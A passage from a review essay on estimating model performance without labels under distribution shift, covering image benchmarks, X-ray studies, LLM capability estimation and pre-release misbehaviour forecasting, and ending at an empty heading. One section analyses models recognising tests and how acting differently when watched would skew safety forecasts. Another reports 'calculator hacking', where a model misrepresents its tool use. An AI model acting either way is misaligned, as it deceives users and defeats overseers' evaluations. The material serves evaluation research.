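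Yu and colleagues' main conclusion is that current methods do well on artificial damage but generally fail on natural shifts. Their full results support the contrast. On the four data sets of artificially damaged images, the correlation exceeded 0.7 in 60 per cent of the combinations of method and data set, compared with only 31 per cent on the other 25 data sets.

"Generally fail" is too harsh for the best methods. Thresholded confidence and agreement on the line were each effective on 16 of those 25 data sets, and optimal transport with a threshold was effective on 14. Artificial damage can also be difficult, since only two of the ten methods were effective on a severely damaged version of ImageNet with smaller images. One method, meta-distribution energy, makes the paper's averages look worse than they should, because its score fell as accuracy rose on 23 of the 29 data sets. Leaving out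 this method raises the average correlation on damaged CIFAR-10 images from 0.75 to 0.92.

Even the best methods were sometimes badly wrong. On the tissue patches, agreement on the line had a correlation of −0.64, so a hospital that followed its ranking would have tended to choose a worse network than if it had picked at random. A company that checked whether the agreement rates follow a line would have had some warning, since Baek and colleagues had found that they do not on this data set.

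The benchmark has no column for the held-out score, so it does not measure how much the methods improve on that score as a predictor. On ImageNet-V2 and the satellite images, Miller and colleagues found that held-out accuracy alone predicted accuracy on the new data almost perfectly. In those two rows, the methods' correlations of 0.96 and above may therefore be no better than what the company's existing test results would give.

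ODP-Bench also ranks many networks in one domain, while NGP concerns one fixed network. The difference matters for the nuclear norm, which followed each network's accuracy across altered data sets almost perfectly in the earlier comparison of confidence and dispersity, but has an average rank correlation across networks of only 0.46 in ODP-Bench. A likely reason is that networks differ in how extreme their probabilities are, whatever their accuracy. This tendency stays roughly constant when one network meets new conditions, but it distorts comparisons between networks. Yu and colleagues note that several earlier papers got correlations above 0.95 by comparing only networks of the same design. ODP-Bench may therefore underestimate how well a method can rank domains for a single network, and it does not measure errors in the predicted level of accuracy.

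### Predicting what a clinic needs to know

Accuracy is a poor measure of a test for a rare disease, because a network that never flags anyone would be right about nearly every patient. Doctors need to know recall and precision, which is the share of flagged patients who are ill. *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) tested whether unlabelled X-rays are enough to estimate both.

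They used three public collections of chest X-rays, with between 112,000 and 223,000 images each. On each collection, they trained three networks, one each to detect fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung. They then estimated how well each of the nine networks would perform on the other two collections, and compared the estimates with the performance measured using the labels.

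Most existing methods estimate only accuracy, so the researchers adapted two of them. Their version of thresholded confidence uses one threshold for flagged images and another for cleared ones. On held-out data, they set the threshold for flagged images so that the share of them above it equals the measured precision. They set the threshold for cleared images so that the share of them above it equals the share of cleared patients who are healthy.

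Suppose a network flags 200 of 2,000 new X-rays, and 120 of these exceed the threshold for flagged images. The estimate is 120 correct flags and 80 false alarms. If 1,764 of the 1,800 cleared X-rays exceed the other threshold, the network has missed an estimated 36 patients. Its estimated accuracy is 94.2 per cent and its estimated recall is 120/156, or 77 per cent.

The example also shows why recall is so hard to estimate. If the network missed 72 patients instead of 36, the estimate for cleared images was off by only 2 percentage points and the estimate of overall accuracy by 1.8. But the true recall is then 120/192, or 62.5 per cent, so the recall estimate was off by more than 14 points.

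The table gives the average prediction errors, in percentage points, when the X-rays came from a different collection. Specificity is the share of healthy patients that the network classifies as healthy.

| Method | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 6.4 | 12.4 | 10.3 | 47.6 |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.4 | 16.0 | 7.3 | 23.6 |
| Thresholded confidence, separate thresholds | 2.8 | 10.5 | 3.1 | 14.8 |
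| Difference of confidences | 6.8 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 19.2 |
| Difference of confidences, separate corrections | 3.6 | 18.8 | 3.5 | 15.5 |

Separate thresholds gave the lowest error in all four columns and more than halved the error for accuracy. This agrees with *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores* (2022), from Imperial College London, which introduced class-specific versions of the same methods and reported that they improved accuracy estimates by 18 per cent under natural shifts.

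Flühmann and colleagues write that their methods "reliably predicted" clinically relevant measures. The table supports this for accuracy and specificity but not for recall or precision. If the estimated recall is 80 per cent and may be off by 10 points in either direction, the network could miss as few as one ill patient in ten or as many as three. Treating flagged and cleared images separately did not always help. When the difference of confidences was used this way, its recall estimates were the worst of all five methods. Within the same collection, by contrast, the method with separate thresholds was off by 0.9 points for precision and 4 for recall, so most of the error came from the change of collection. The study does not compare the estimates with the held-out values themselves.

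### Ranking cities and product categories

*Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) ranks domains instead of networks. It uses two data sets. In one, classifiers sort over 14,000 tweets from 15 American cities into offensive and inoffensive. In the other, they sort 3,000 Amazon reviews from each of 15 product categories into positive, neutral and negative.

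For each text, a second model predicts whether the classifier's output is wrong. The estimated accuracy in a city is the share of its texts for which the second model predicts no error. The researchers used each city in turn as the source of labelled examples, estimated the accuracy in the other cities, and compared the ranking of those cities by estimated accuracy with their ranking by true accuracy. They did the same with the product categories.

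| Model that guesses the errors | Cities | Product categories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.635 | −0.015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.625 | 0.392 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.527 | −0.086 |
| RoBERTa | 0.419 | −0.057 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.314 | −0.139 |
| Linear classifier | 0.126 | 0.346 |

The best model for the cities was useless for the products, and only Llama did fairly well on both. Rammouz and colleagues give two explanations. One is that true accuracy varies less across the product categories than across the cities (a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points compared with 2.8), so small errors in the estimates can change the order. To test this, they added artificial errors to only some domains. As the gap in true accuracy widened, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.8.

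This makes the weak result for products less worrying in practice. If a classifier labels 70 per cent of reviews correctly in one category and 71 per cent in another, few decisions depend on which category ranks higher. With 3,000 reviews per category, chance alone would make measured accuracies vary by about 0.8 points, so part of the measured order might change with a new sample.

Their other explanation is that a ranking is reliable when the predicted errors match the classifier's real ones. In the experiment with artificial errors, the correlation stayed more stable when they added errors only to texts on which the second model already predicted one. But the model with the most correct predictions does not necessarily give the best ranking. On the tweets, the linear classifier's predictions were correct most often, 82.5 per cent of the time, but its ranking was the worst, while Gemma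 gave the best ranking with only 68.7 per cent of its predictions correct.

A model that never predicted a classifier error would be right about 81 per cent of the tweets, since that is the classifiers' average accuracy. But it would give every city the same estimate, so it could not rank them. To rank the cities, a model's predicted error rate has to rise and fall with the real one. The model can misjudge many individual tweets as long as those mistakes are about equally common in every city.

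### Predicting with no data from the new domain

All these methods need a sample from the target domain. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, try to rank networks by their performance in new domains using only images from the old one. They reason that a dependable network should give similar outputs for two images that mean the same thing, even if the images differ in position, exposure or other details.

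For chest X-rays, they pair consecutive images of the same patient, taken at different visits, and compare them with random pairs of images from different patients. With f for the network, SV for the average of ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖² over same-patient pairs, and AV for the same average over random pairs, the score is

STAMP = 1 − SV/AV.

If a network's outputs differ by 0.02 on average between two images of the same patient and by 0.10 between images of different patients, the score is 0.8. The score approaches 1 when a patient's images always get nearly the same output, and it is 0 when those outputs differ as much as the outputs for different patients. For everyday photographs, two pictures of the same ImageNet class replace the two images of one patient. The calculation uses 2,000 pairs of each kind and takes about 12 seconds per network.

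A network could score high without recognizing disease, because one that responded to a patient's build would also give that patient's images similar outputs. A network also gets a lower score when it correctly detects that a patient fell ill between two visits. The researchers still kept pairs of images with different labels, because the labels in the collection are often wrong. The score predicted performance better with these pairs included than with only the pairs whose labels matched.

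They calculated the score for 44 networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then measured each network's AUROC, here the probability that it rates a random ill patient above a random healthy one, on four other collections. The table gives the rank correlation between the score and that AUROC.

| Ranking networks by | Vietnam (VinDr) | Stanford (CheXpert) | MIMIC | RSNA, pneumonia only | Average |
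|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAMP | 0.855 | 0.851 | 0.844 | 0.311 | 0.715 |
| Held-out AUROC | 0.861 | 0.869 | 0.887 | 0.291 | 0.727 |
| Thresholded confidence | 0.448 | 0.442 | 0.402 | 0.229 | 0.380 |
| Agreement on the line | 0.234 | 0.413 | 0.357 | 0.274 | 0.320 |

Mahbub and Biswas emphasize that STAMP beats two methods that need images from the new hospital. This is less surprising than it sounds, because those methods were designed to estimate accuracy for images with one label each, whereas an X-ray can show several diseases and the measure here is AUROC. The comparison with held-out AUROC is more important. Held-out AUROC ranks the networks slightly better than STAMP does on average and in three of the four collections. The paper lists it only as a reference because it uses labels, but those labels come from the old domain, and anyone who has tested the networks already has them.

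STAMP may still be useful alongside the held-out AUROC. Among networks with a similar held-out AUROC, those with a higher STAMP score tended to do better in Vietnam, with a partial rank correlation of 0.545. For pneumonia, calculating STAMP only from the networks' outputs for that disease raised the correlation from 0.311 to 0.663.

The results on everyday photographs were even stronger. For 27 networks trained on ImageNet, the rank correlation with accuracy was between 0.905 and 0.984 on five shifted collections, and between 0.662 and 0.949 after accounting for held-out accuracy. However, the paper contradicts itself in interpreting this range, claiming in one place that the extra information grows with the size of the shift and in another that it shrinks, while citing nearly the same numbers.

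STAMP gives each network the same score for every domain. It would rank ten networks in the same order for Hanoi and for Stanford, so it measures general robustness rather than performance in a specific operating domain. The score also doesn't predict a network's AUROC. To use it to flag networks whose AUROC in Vietnam would fall below a chosen limit, the researchers set aside 35 per cent of the networks for calibration, which requires labelled Vietnamese X-rays.

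### When do predictions succeed?

The size of a shift does not reliably indicate whether a prediction will be accurate. Neighbourhood invariance, one of the ten methods in ODP-Bench, checks how often a network's output stays the same under slight changes to an image. It became less effective as artificial damage grew worse, which suggests that prediction is easier on small shifts. But nine of the ten methods were effective on objects with new backgrounds, which is a large shift. Yu and colleagues think this is because new backgrounds mostly change the inputs and leave the relationship between inputs and labels intact.

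Predictions are far less accurate when a shortcut that the network learned fails in the new domain. Yu and colleagues built three test sets, each from a group of people or birds on which a shortcut fails, and at most one method was effective on each set. In the collection of faces, for example, most blond people are women, so networks confidently misjudge blond men. Each test set contains only one class, which alone might have caused the failure. To check, the researchers ranked networks on one class at a time in a collection of photographs, paintings and drawings without such a strong shortcut. The average correlation of five methods was between 0.64 and 0.79 for every class, so the shortcuts are the more likely cause of the failure for these methods.

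Flühmann and colleagues deliberately produced such a failure by adding two white bars to X-rays. In training, the bars correctly indicated whether there was fluid around the lungs in 80 per cent of cases. The researchers varied this share from 0 to 100 per cent in the test images. All the methods detected the fall in performance when the shortcut stopped working, but underestimated its size. When the shortcut worked more often than in training, the methods underestimated performance.

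Changes in class balance cause different errors. The same researchers changed the share of patients with fluid around the lungs from the original 38 per cent to values between 5 and 95 per cent. As in the melanoma app, such a change affects precision but not recall or specificity. Methods that applied a single threshold or correction to all outputs estimated recall and specificity well but precision poorly. Methods with separate thresholds or corrections tracked the changes in precision better, though still with large errors, and wrongly predicted changes in recall and specificity. A hospital would have to know whether the disease is more or less common among its own patients than in the original data before it could pick the right method. Flühmann and colleagues recommend combining performance estimates with methods that identify the type of shift.

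Optimal transport can reverse the ranking of the networks when the class frequencies change. The test set of blond men contains only the blond class, so a network that wrongly assigns many of them to the other class matches the expected mixture of classes better than one that recognizes them all, and so gets a better score. This probably explains the correlation of −0.83.

The accuracy of the predictions also depends on how the network was pretrained and on its design. On the photographs, paintings and drawings, thresholded confidence, neighbourhood invariance and optimal transport with a threshold ranked networks better when the networks had first learned from general images by comparing examples instead of predicting labels. Yu and colleagues suggest that such networks are less overconfident. Most methods, but not thresholded confidence, were less effective for a large vision transformer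 than for an older, smaller design.

Finally, a method is more likely to succeed if the new domain resembles the shifts on which its designers developed it. Earlier papers most often test on artificially damaged images, and some methods also need such images to fit the line they use for prediction. Confidence is also a poor guide to whether an input is truly unfamiliar. Roschewitz (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, explains that a classifier's probabilities reflect doubt between overlapping classes, but are poor at revealing that the network has never seen this type of input. A small prediction error on blurred photographs is therefore weak evidence that a method will work at a new hospital. A company with labelled data from several hospitals can get better evidence by leaving out one hospital at a time, predicting the network's performance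 there, and comparing the prediction with the performance measured from the labels.

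## Does the task carry over to large language models?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one short piece (token) at a time. A company that offers one to the public, like the maker of a pedestrian detector, needs to predict how it will perform in use. But researchers designed most of the methods described so far for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of classes, and a language model has no such list.

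A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token in a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The same fact expressed in a single token would have a probability of 0.9. The probability of an answer is also split among its different wordings. Methods that compare outputs with expected class frequencies cannot run without classes.

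Many requests also have no single correct answer. Two good summaries of an article may have few words in common, so a person or, often, another language model has to judge each one. Predicting performance then means predicting these judgments, including the mistaken ones.

A camera on a car always films roads, but the users of a chat assistant choose its tasks. They ask the same assistant for poems, tax advice and computer code, and they try new things as they learn what it can do. In the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked how often ChatGPT misbehaved in various ways. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, although changes to the model's instructions may explain part of this.

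Some changes between domains don't appear in the text. A doctor and a patient may type the same question about a drug but need different answers. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that ignoring such hidden variables can make performance estimates for a new domain too optimistic.

### Label-free estimates for a language model

*On the Evaluation of Capability Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 label-free methods on ten data sets. Its benchmark, AEBench, includes seven sets of classification or multiple-choice questions and three sets of questions whose answers appear in a given passage. The main results come from one small model, Llama3-8B.

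Five of the methods estimate performance directly, for example from average confidence. The other seven each use one feature of the data, such as the entropy of the model's outputs, and learn from labelled sets of questions how that feature relates to performance. Hu and colleagues also used linear regression to try all 120 combinations of two or more of these features.

These are the average errors when the labelled and unlabelled questions came from the same data set:

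| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | 28.66 |
| Average confidence after temperature scaling | 19.21 |
| Thresholded confidence | 4.38 |
| Assuming the score on the labelled questions | 3.50 |
| Regression on entropy | 3.40 |
| Regression on margin, entropy and MDE | 3.36 |

The last row shows the best of the 120 combinations. The margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities, and MDE (model differential entropy) is another uncertainty score computed from the same probabilities. This combination is only 0.14 points better than assuming the old score, and some of that gain is probably luck, because it is the best of 120 attempts on the same data.

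An old score should predict performance well when the domain hasn't changed, so the harder test is to learn from one data set and predict performance on another. The table gives some results from this harder test. Each error is from the method that did best on that pair of data sets.

| Labelled questions | New questions | Score on labelled questions (%) | Score on new questions (%) | Smallest error (points) |
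|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA, reading comprehension | Questions about summaries | 85.7 | 60.7 | 24.9 |
| CosmosQA | MMLU, general knowledge and reasoning | 85.7 | 61.3 | 3.7 |
| Film reviews | Amazon reviews | 65.7 | 62.1 | 3.6 |
| SQuAD, answers in a passage | TriviaQA, Wikipedia passages | 94.4 | 65.6 | 26.2 |
| TriviaQA, web passages | TriviaQA, Wikipedia passages | 70.6 | 65.6 | 3.9 |

In the first and fourth rows, performance fell by about 25 and 29 points, and even the best method missed nearly all of the fall. The small error for Amazon reviews is weak evidence for these methods, because performance there was only 3.6 points lower than on film reviews. The second row is better evidence for label-free estimates, because thresholded confidence came within 4 points of the actual performance after a fall of 24. But a company could not have known beforehand that this method would work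 for MMLU and that none would work for the summaries.

Hu and colleagues conclude that a change of data set degrades estimates for classification less than estimates for written answers. The evidence for this is thin because it includes only three sets of written answers. The measure for those sets is also crude, since it is the share of the reference answer's tokens that appear in the output. An output of "not Paris" would get full marks where "Paris" is correct.

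### Matching a task's demands to a model's abilities

Another approach describes what each task requires, much as context features describe a street scene. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides scoring guides for 18 kinds of demand. Eleven concern general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five concern fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a task is and how much work it involves.

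Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above. In one puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look might score 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people on a sample of the questions.

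A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. To measure success at level 3 of logical reasoning, the researchers use only questions whose other demands are no higher than 3. Otherwise a model might fail a question because it doesn't know enough chemistry, and the failure would be counted as one of logical reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues, in the version that *Nature* published in 2026, give the example of a DeepSeek model with an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems, has demands of 2 and 1 on these scales. The model got 90.5 per cent of GSM8K right, but only 13.3 per cent of OlymMATH Hard, where typical demands are around 4 and sometimes 5. Both benchmarks supposedly test mathematical reasoning, so someone who knew only the first score would have badly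 overestimated the second.

The researchers make their predictions with a random forest instead of comparing the two profiles directly. They train it on one model's past results to estimate the probability of success from a question's demand levels and a score for how hard the answer is to guess. New questions need demand scores, but their correct answers don't have to be known. As with context features, the method assumes that the model does equally well on old and new questions with the same demands.

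The researchers tested this on 15 language models and compared it with a fine-tuned language model and a decision forest that uses word embeddings, both of which work from a question's wording. AUROC measures how well the predictions separate questions a language model gets right from those it gets wrong. These averages give more weight to stronger models.

| New questions | AUROC, demand levels | AUROC, fine-tuned model | AUROC, word embeddings | Calibration error, demand levels |
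|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 | 1.1 points |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 | 2.2 points |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 | 3.7 points |

The last column matters most for NGP because averaging the predicted probabilities, like averaging confidences, gives an estimate of accuracy. Calibration error is the average size of the gap between predicted and actual success rates across groups of questions with similar predictions. Gaps in opposite directions cancel in the overall average, so the accuracy estimate cannot be off by more than the calibration error. An error of at most 3.7 points on unfamiliar benchmarks would be very good. But the paper gives only one figure per model for all the withheld benchmarks together, so the error on any single benchmark may be much larger.

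Microsoft's article *ADeLe* claims that the method predicts the performance of models such as GPT-4o with about 88 per cent accuracy. This figure probably comes from the AUROC of 0.88 for predictions about GPT-4o on familiar tasks, but AUROC is not the share of predictions that are correct. On new benchmarks, the AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.83.

The predictions were worse for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, with AUROC falling from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of questions hard enough to make such models fail. Current models are far more capable than o1, so the scales need harder questions before anyone can rely on those scales for a new release. The researchers also tested only benchmark questions that a program could mark, whereas chat assistants often receive requests with no agreed answer.

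### Forecasts that OpenAI checked after release

A developer that already runs a chat service can use its users' past conversations to forecast how a new model will behave, and these are better than benchmarks. Williams and colleagues took conversations from ChatGPT, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A second model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of replies showing each kind of misbehaviour was the forecast of its rate in the new model. After release, the researchers ran the same check on real traffic.

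Because the second model supplies labels, this approach is closer to a labelled test than to a label-free estimate. The developer still has to assume that future conversations will resemble past ones and that the simulation works like the real service.

The main trial tested forecasts for GPT-5.4, the successor to GPT-5.2. The researchers improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, but finalized their forecasts before looking at the real rates. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

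| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

The method predicts the direction of a change better than the exact rate. Over three successive releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of one kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual test, which consists of prompts that made earlier models misbehave, did so in 7.

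The simplest baseline for predicting the rates themselves is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The simulation was more accurate than this baseline for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its overall score was no better. It beat the baseline for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. The simulation is therefore most useful for warning of large changes.

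Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo replies in its own conversations. Because these conversations came from the right domain, any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation. Simulation error accounted for most of the largest misses. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

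People's requests to ChatGPT therefore changed too little between these two models to cause the largest errors. Williams and colleagues caution that this may not hold when a new model can do something its predecessor could not, such as use a new tool.

Tools make the simulation harder. A model that edits files or sends messages could do real damage during the test, so another language model has to invent the tools' responses. In a trial on OpenAI employees' coding sessions, a judge model compared a real session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6 per cent of the time at first. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

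Outsiders without access to a company's private conversations can use public ones. Forecasts based on WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT traffic. Neither source helps much with very rare failures, since a sample of 1 million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

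### Models that can recognize a test

A language model may detect signs that someone is testing it and respond to them, which would break the assumption that performance in a given context is stable. A pedestrian detector, by contrast, responds to a street image the same way whether an engineer or a car supplies it.

To measure how recognizable tests are, Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classed between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The model can distinguish tests from real use when asked, but this experiment does not establish that it notices the difference while answering or that it then behaves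 differently.

If a model did behave differently, the effect on a forecast could be large. Suppose it misbehaves in 0.1 per cent of conversations that it takes for tests and in 2 per cent of those it takes for real. If it recognizes 99 per cent of the test prompts, the measured rate is

0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.12 per cent.

In real use, where it mistakes 5 per cent of conversations for tests, the rate is

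0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 per cent,

about 16 times as high. Reweighting could correct this only by relying on the 1 per cent of test prompts that the model took for real, and nobody knows for certain which those are.

Developers look for the problem by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because such remarks were too common for the results to be reliable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that a lack of remarks does not prove a model is unaware of being tested, because it may recognize a test without mentioning it.

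Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that a model is being tested. GPT-5.2 classed replayed conversations as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. But replay works only for tasks that people already give to models. According to the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, many of the risks the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in real use. Developers would then have no real conversations to replay, and a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone, however realistic the setting.

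## What does dependable use in an unconstrained environment still require?

Before approving a product, safety engineers need evidence that harmful failures will be rare enough in the stated conditions of use, and a measure of how uncertain that evidence is. An NGP prediction can supply part of this, but it usually estimates the average performance of one component, and its error is typically far larger than the failure rates engineers must demonstrate.

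*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) reports that the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, someone who flew once a day could expect to fly for about 25,000 years before dying in a crash. Dietterich's talk *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025) gives an acceptable risk of one death in 100 million hours for a self-driving lorry on a motorway. Showing this through test driving alone would take about 300 million hours without a death, or 34,000 years for one lorry driving day and night.

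The National Academies committee compares 97 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with an error rate of one in a billion, which it calls a common baseline for safety-critical systems. It concludes that machine learning alone cannot reach that baseline. The comparison is loose, because mislabelling a photograph harms nobody, but it explains why engineers first set a limit for the whole system and then work out what the network must achieve.

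Hawkins (2025) derives the performance required of a stop-sign detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide for the British standards body BSI. Engineers first decide how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. They then use the number of signs it will meet over that distance to calculate the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The camera's frame rate and the vehicle's braking distance determine how many images of each sign the network has to get right. In the example, it must detect stop signs in 95 per cent of the frames taken within 80 metres of them. For a new country, an NGP method would have to predict this detection rate.

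### What current rules ask for

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system is not good enough, for example when a camera system misses a pedestrian in low sun. It defines the goal as the absence of unreasonable risk from these hazards. A company sets an acceptance criterion, the risk it considers tolerable, and a validation target, the amount of testing needed to show that the product meets the criterion. According to *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022), current approaches rely heavily on records of deaths or crashes per mile or hour to set the criterion, and they express the target as a number of hours or "representative miles". Miles driven in one country may not be representative of driving in another.

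The standard treats known and unknown scenarios separately. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes the aim as proving that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to encounter unknown, unsafe ones. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) observes that the standard permits qualitative criteria but strongly encourages quantitative ones. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) recommends separate targets for each type of scenario, including required coverage and statistical confidence bounds.

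In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. Its introduction explains that applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk, so each project has to build its own safety argument. Some general requirements still apply, and Hawkins lists many of them. Every test case for a component needs pass or fail criteria, and the tests must adequately cover the specified range of inputs. If the network meets its requirements in only part of that range, its developers must report this to the people designing the larger system.

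Hawkins's list of requirements doesn't mention label-free estimates. A company could include one in its safety argument, perhaps to justify where it tested most. It could hardly use one in place of the tests, because checking whether a detector has passed a test case requires knowing the correct answer.

Hawkins's example also involves a change of country. The developers use about 52,000 images from German roads to build a sign detector for the United Kingdom. They check that the two cameras perform comparably and have the same resolution, remove signs that British roads do not have, and create synthetic images to make up for a shortage of images with heavy rain. These steps make the data more relevant, but they do not provide an estimate of how much the detector's performance will differ on British roads.

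The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that they cover systems that assist or collaborate with people, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to specific areas of aviation. EASA's earlier guidance named several areas where further research was needed to find an efficient and practicable way to comply.

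### Conditions that nobody listed

Even embeddings, which need no list of context features, can miss a condition that nobody thought of. A network learns only the features that help with its training task, and these may not distinguish a new kind of object from familiar ones. Dietterich describes a network trained on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. Training pulled images of these six classes away from the centre of the embedding space. Most images of the other four classes stayed near the centre, but the rest landed among the known classes, where an embedding map could easily count them as tested.

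Dietterich suggests learning better features by training on as much data as possible. A foundation model's training data might not include a OneWheel, an electric skateboard with a single wheel, but the model should have the features to tell it apart from known objects. He adds that no method is guaranteed to detect everything new. According to the National Academies committee, this is because novelty detection works only if the training data vary in all the important ways in which new inputs will differ, and nobody can check this before deployment.

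The Good–Turing estimate from statistics gives a partial answer. The probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If people sort 10,000 randomly chosen street scenes from a new city into kinds, and 30 kinds occur only once, about 0.3 per cent of further scenes should be of a kind they have not seen. Sorting scenes takes much less work than drawing boxes, but the estimate does not measure how dangerous the unseen scenes are. A full solution would put a defensible upper limit on how often the product will encounter something both new and dangerous.

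### Frequencies that are unknown or drift

Suppose that a delivery robot causes harm on 2 in 10,000 trips by day and 10 in 10,000 at night, and the limit is 5. If a share n of trips takes place at night, the overall rate per 10,000 trips is

2 + 8n,

which exceeds the limit when n is above 37.5 per cent. A company that expects 30 per cent of trips to be at night would predict a rate of 4.4 and approve the robot. In December half the trips might be at night, and the rate would be 6. The yearly average could stay below the limit while the robot is too dangerous every winter.

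Predicting a range is safer. The National Academies committee proposes benchmarks that divide a task into scenarios, state how severe the harm in each could be, and give a range of possible frequencies. Developers would have to keep the risk below the limit for every set of frequencies in the range. If night could make up 20 to 35 per cent of the robot's operation, its rate would be between 3.6 and 4.8, and it would pass.

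A very wide range makes this approach useless. If any mixture of day and night is possible, the robot has to pass as if it were always night. The company therefore needs a reason to exclude extreme mixtures, and the committee lists as an open question whether analyzing the task can limit how far conditions will shift. There are long records of daylight and weather, but none for a new type of electric scooter that might fill the pavements within a year.

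### Harm too rare to appear in tests

The most serious failures may not occur in a test of ordinary size. The measured rate of harm is then zero in every context, so reweighting the contexts still gives an estimate of zero.

Dietterich recommends simulating the whole system under conditions that make harm more common, then correcting for this with importance weighting. Developers first build a probability model P of normal operation, including the behaviour of other road users. They then simulate from a different distribution, Q, in which dangerous situations are frequent, and give each harmful case a weight of P/Q. Suppose that a certain collision happens once in a million hours under P and once in 100 hours under Q. In 10,000 simulated hours it should occur about 100 times, each with a weight of 1/10,000, so the estimated rate is

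100 × (1/10,000) / 10,000 = one in a million hours.

Simulating normal traffic would take 100 million hours to produce as many collisions.

One of his examples is a system that detects runways. A search for its weaknesses placed 57.2 per cent of samples in regions where it failed, compared with 0.6 per cent for random sampling. The estimated probability of failure was 0.58 per cent. A few thousand random samples could have measured a rate that high, so the example shows that the search saves computation, but not that it is accurate for events as rare as one in 100 million.

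For such events, an error in P matters more than chance. If simulated pedestrians step into the road a tenth as often as real ones, the estimated rate of the resulting collisions will be about ten times too low. The estimate also omits any harm the simulator cannot produce. A company can test the simulation on events that happen often enough on real roads to be counted, such as emergency braking. If the simulation correctly predicts how often those happen in several cities, its figure for deaths becomes more believable, though it is still an extrapolation.

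### The missing margin of error

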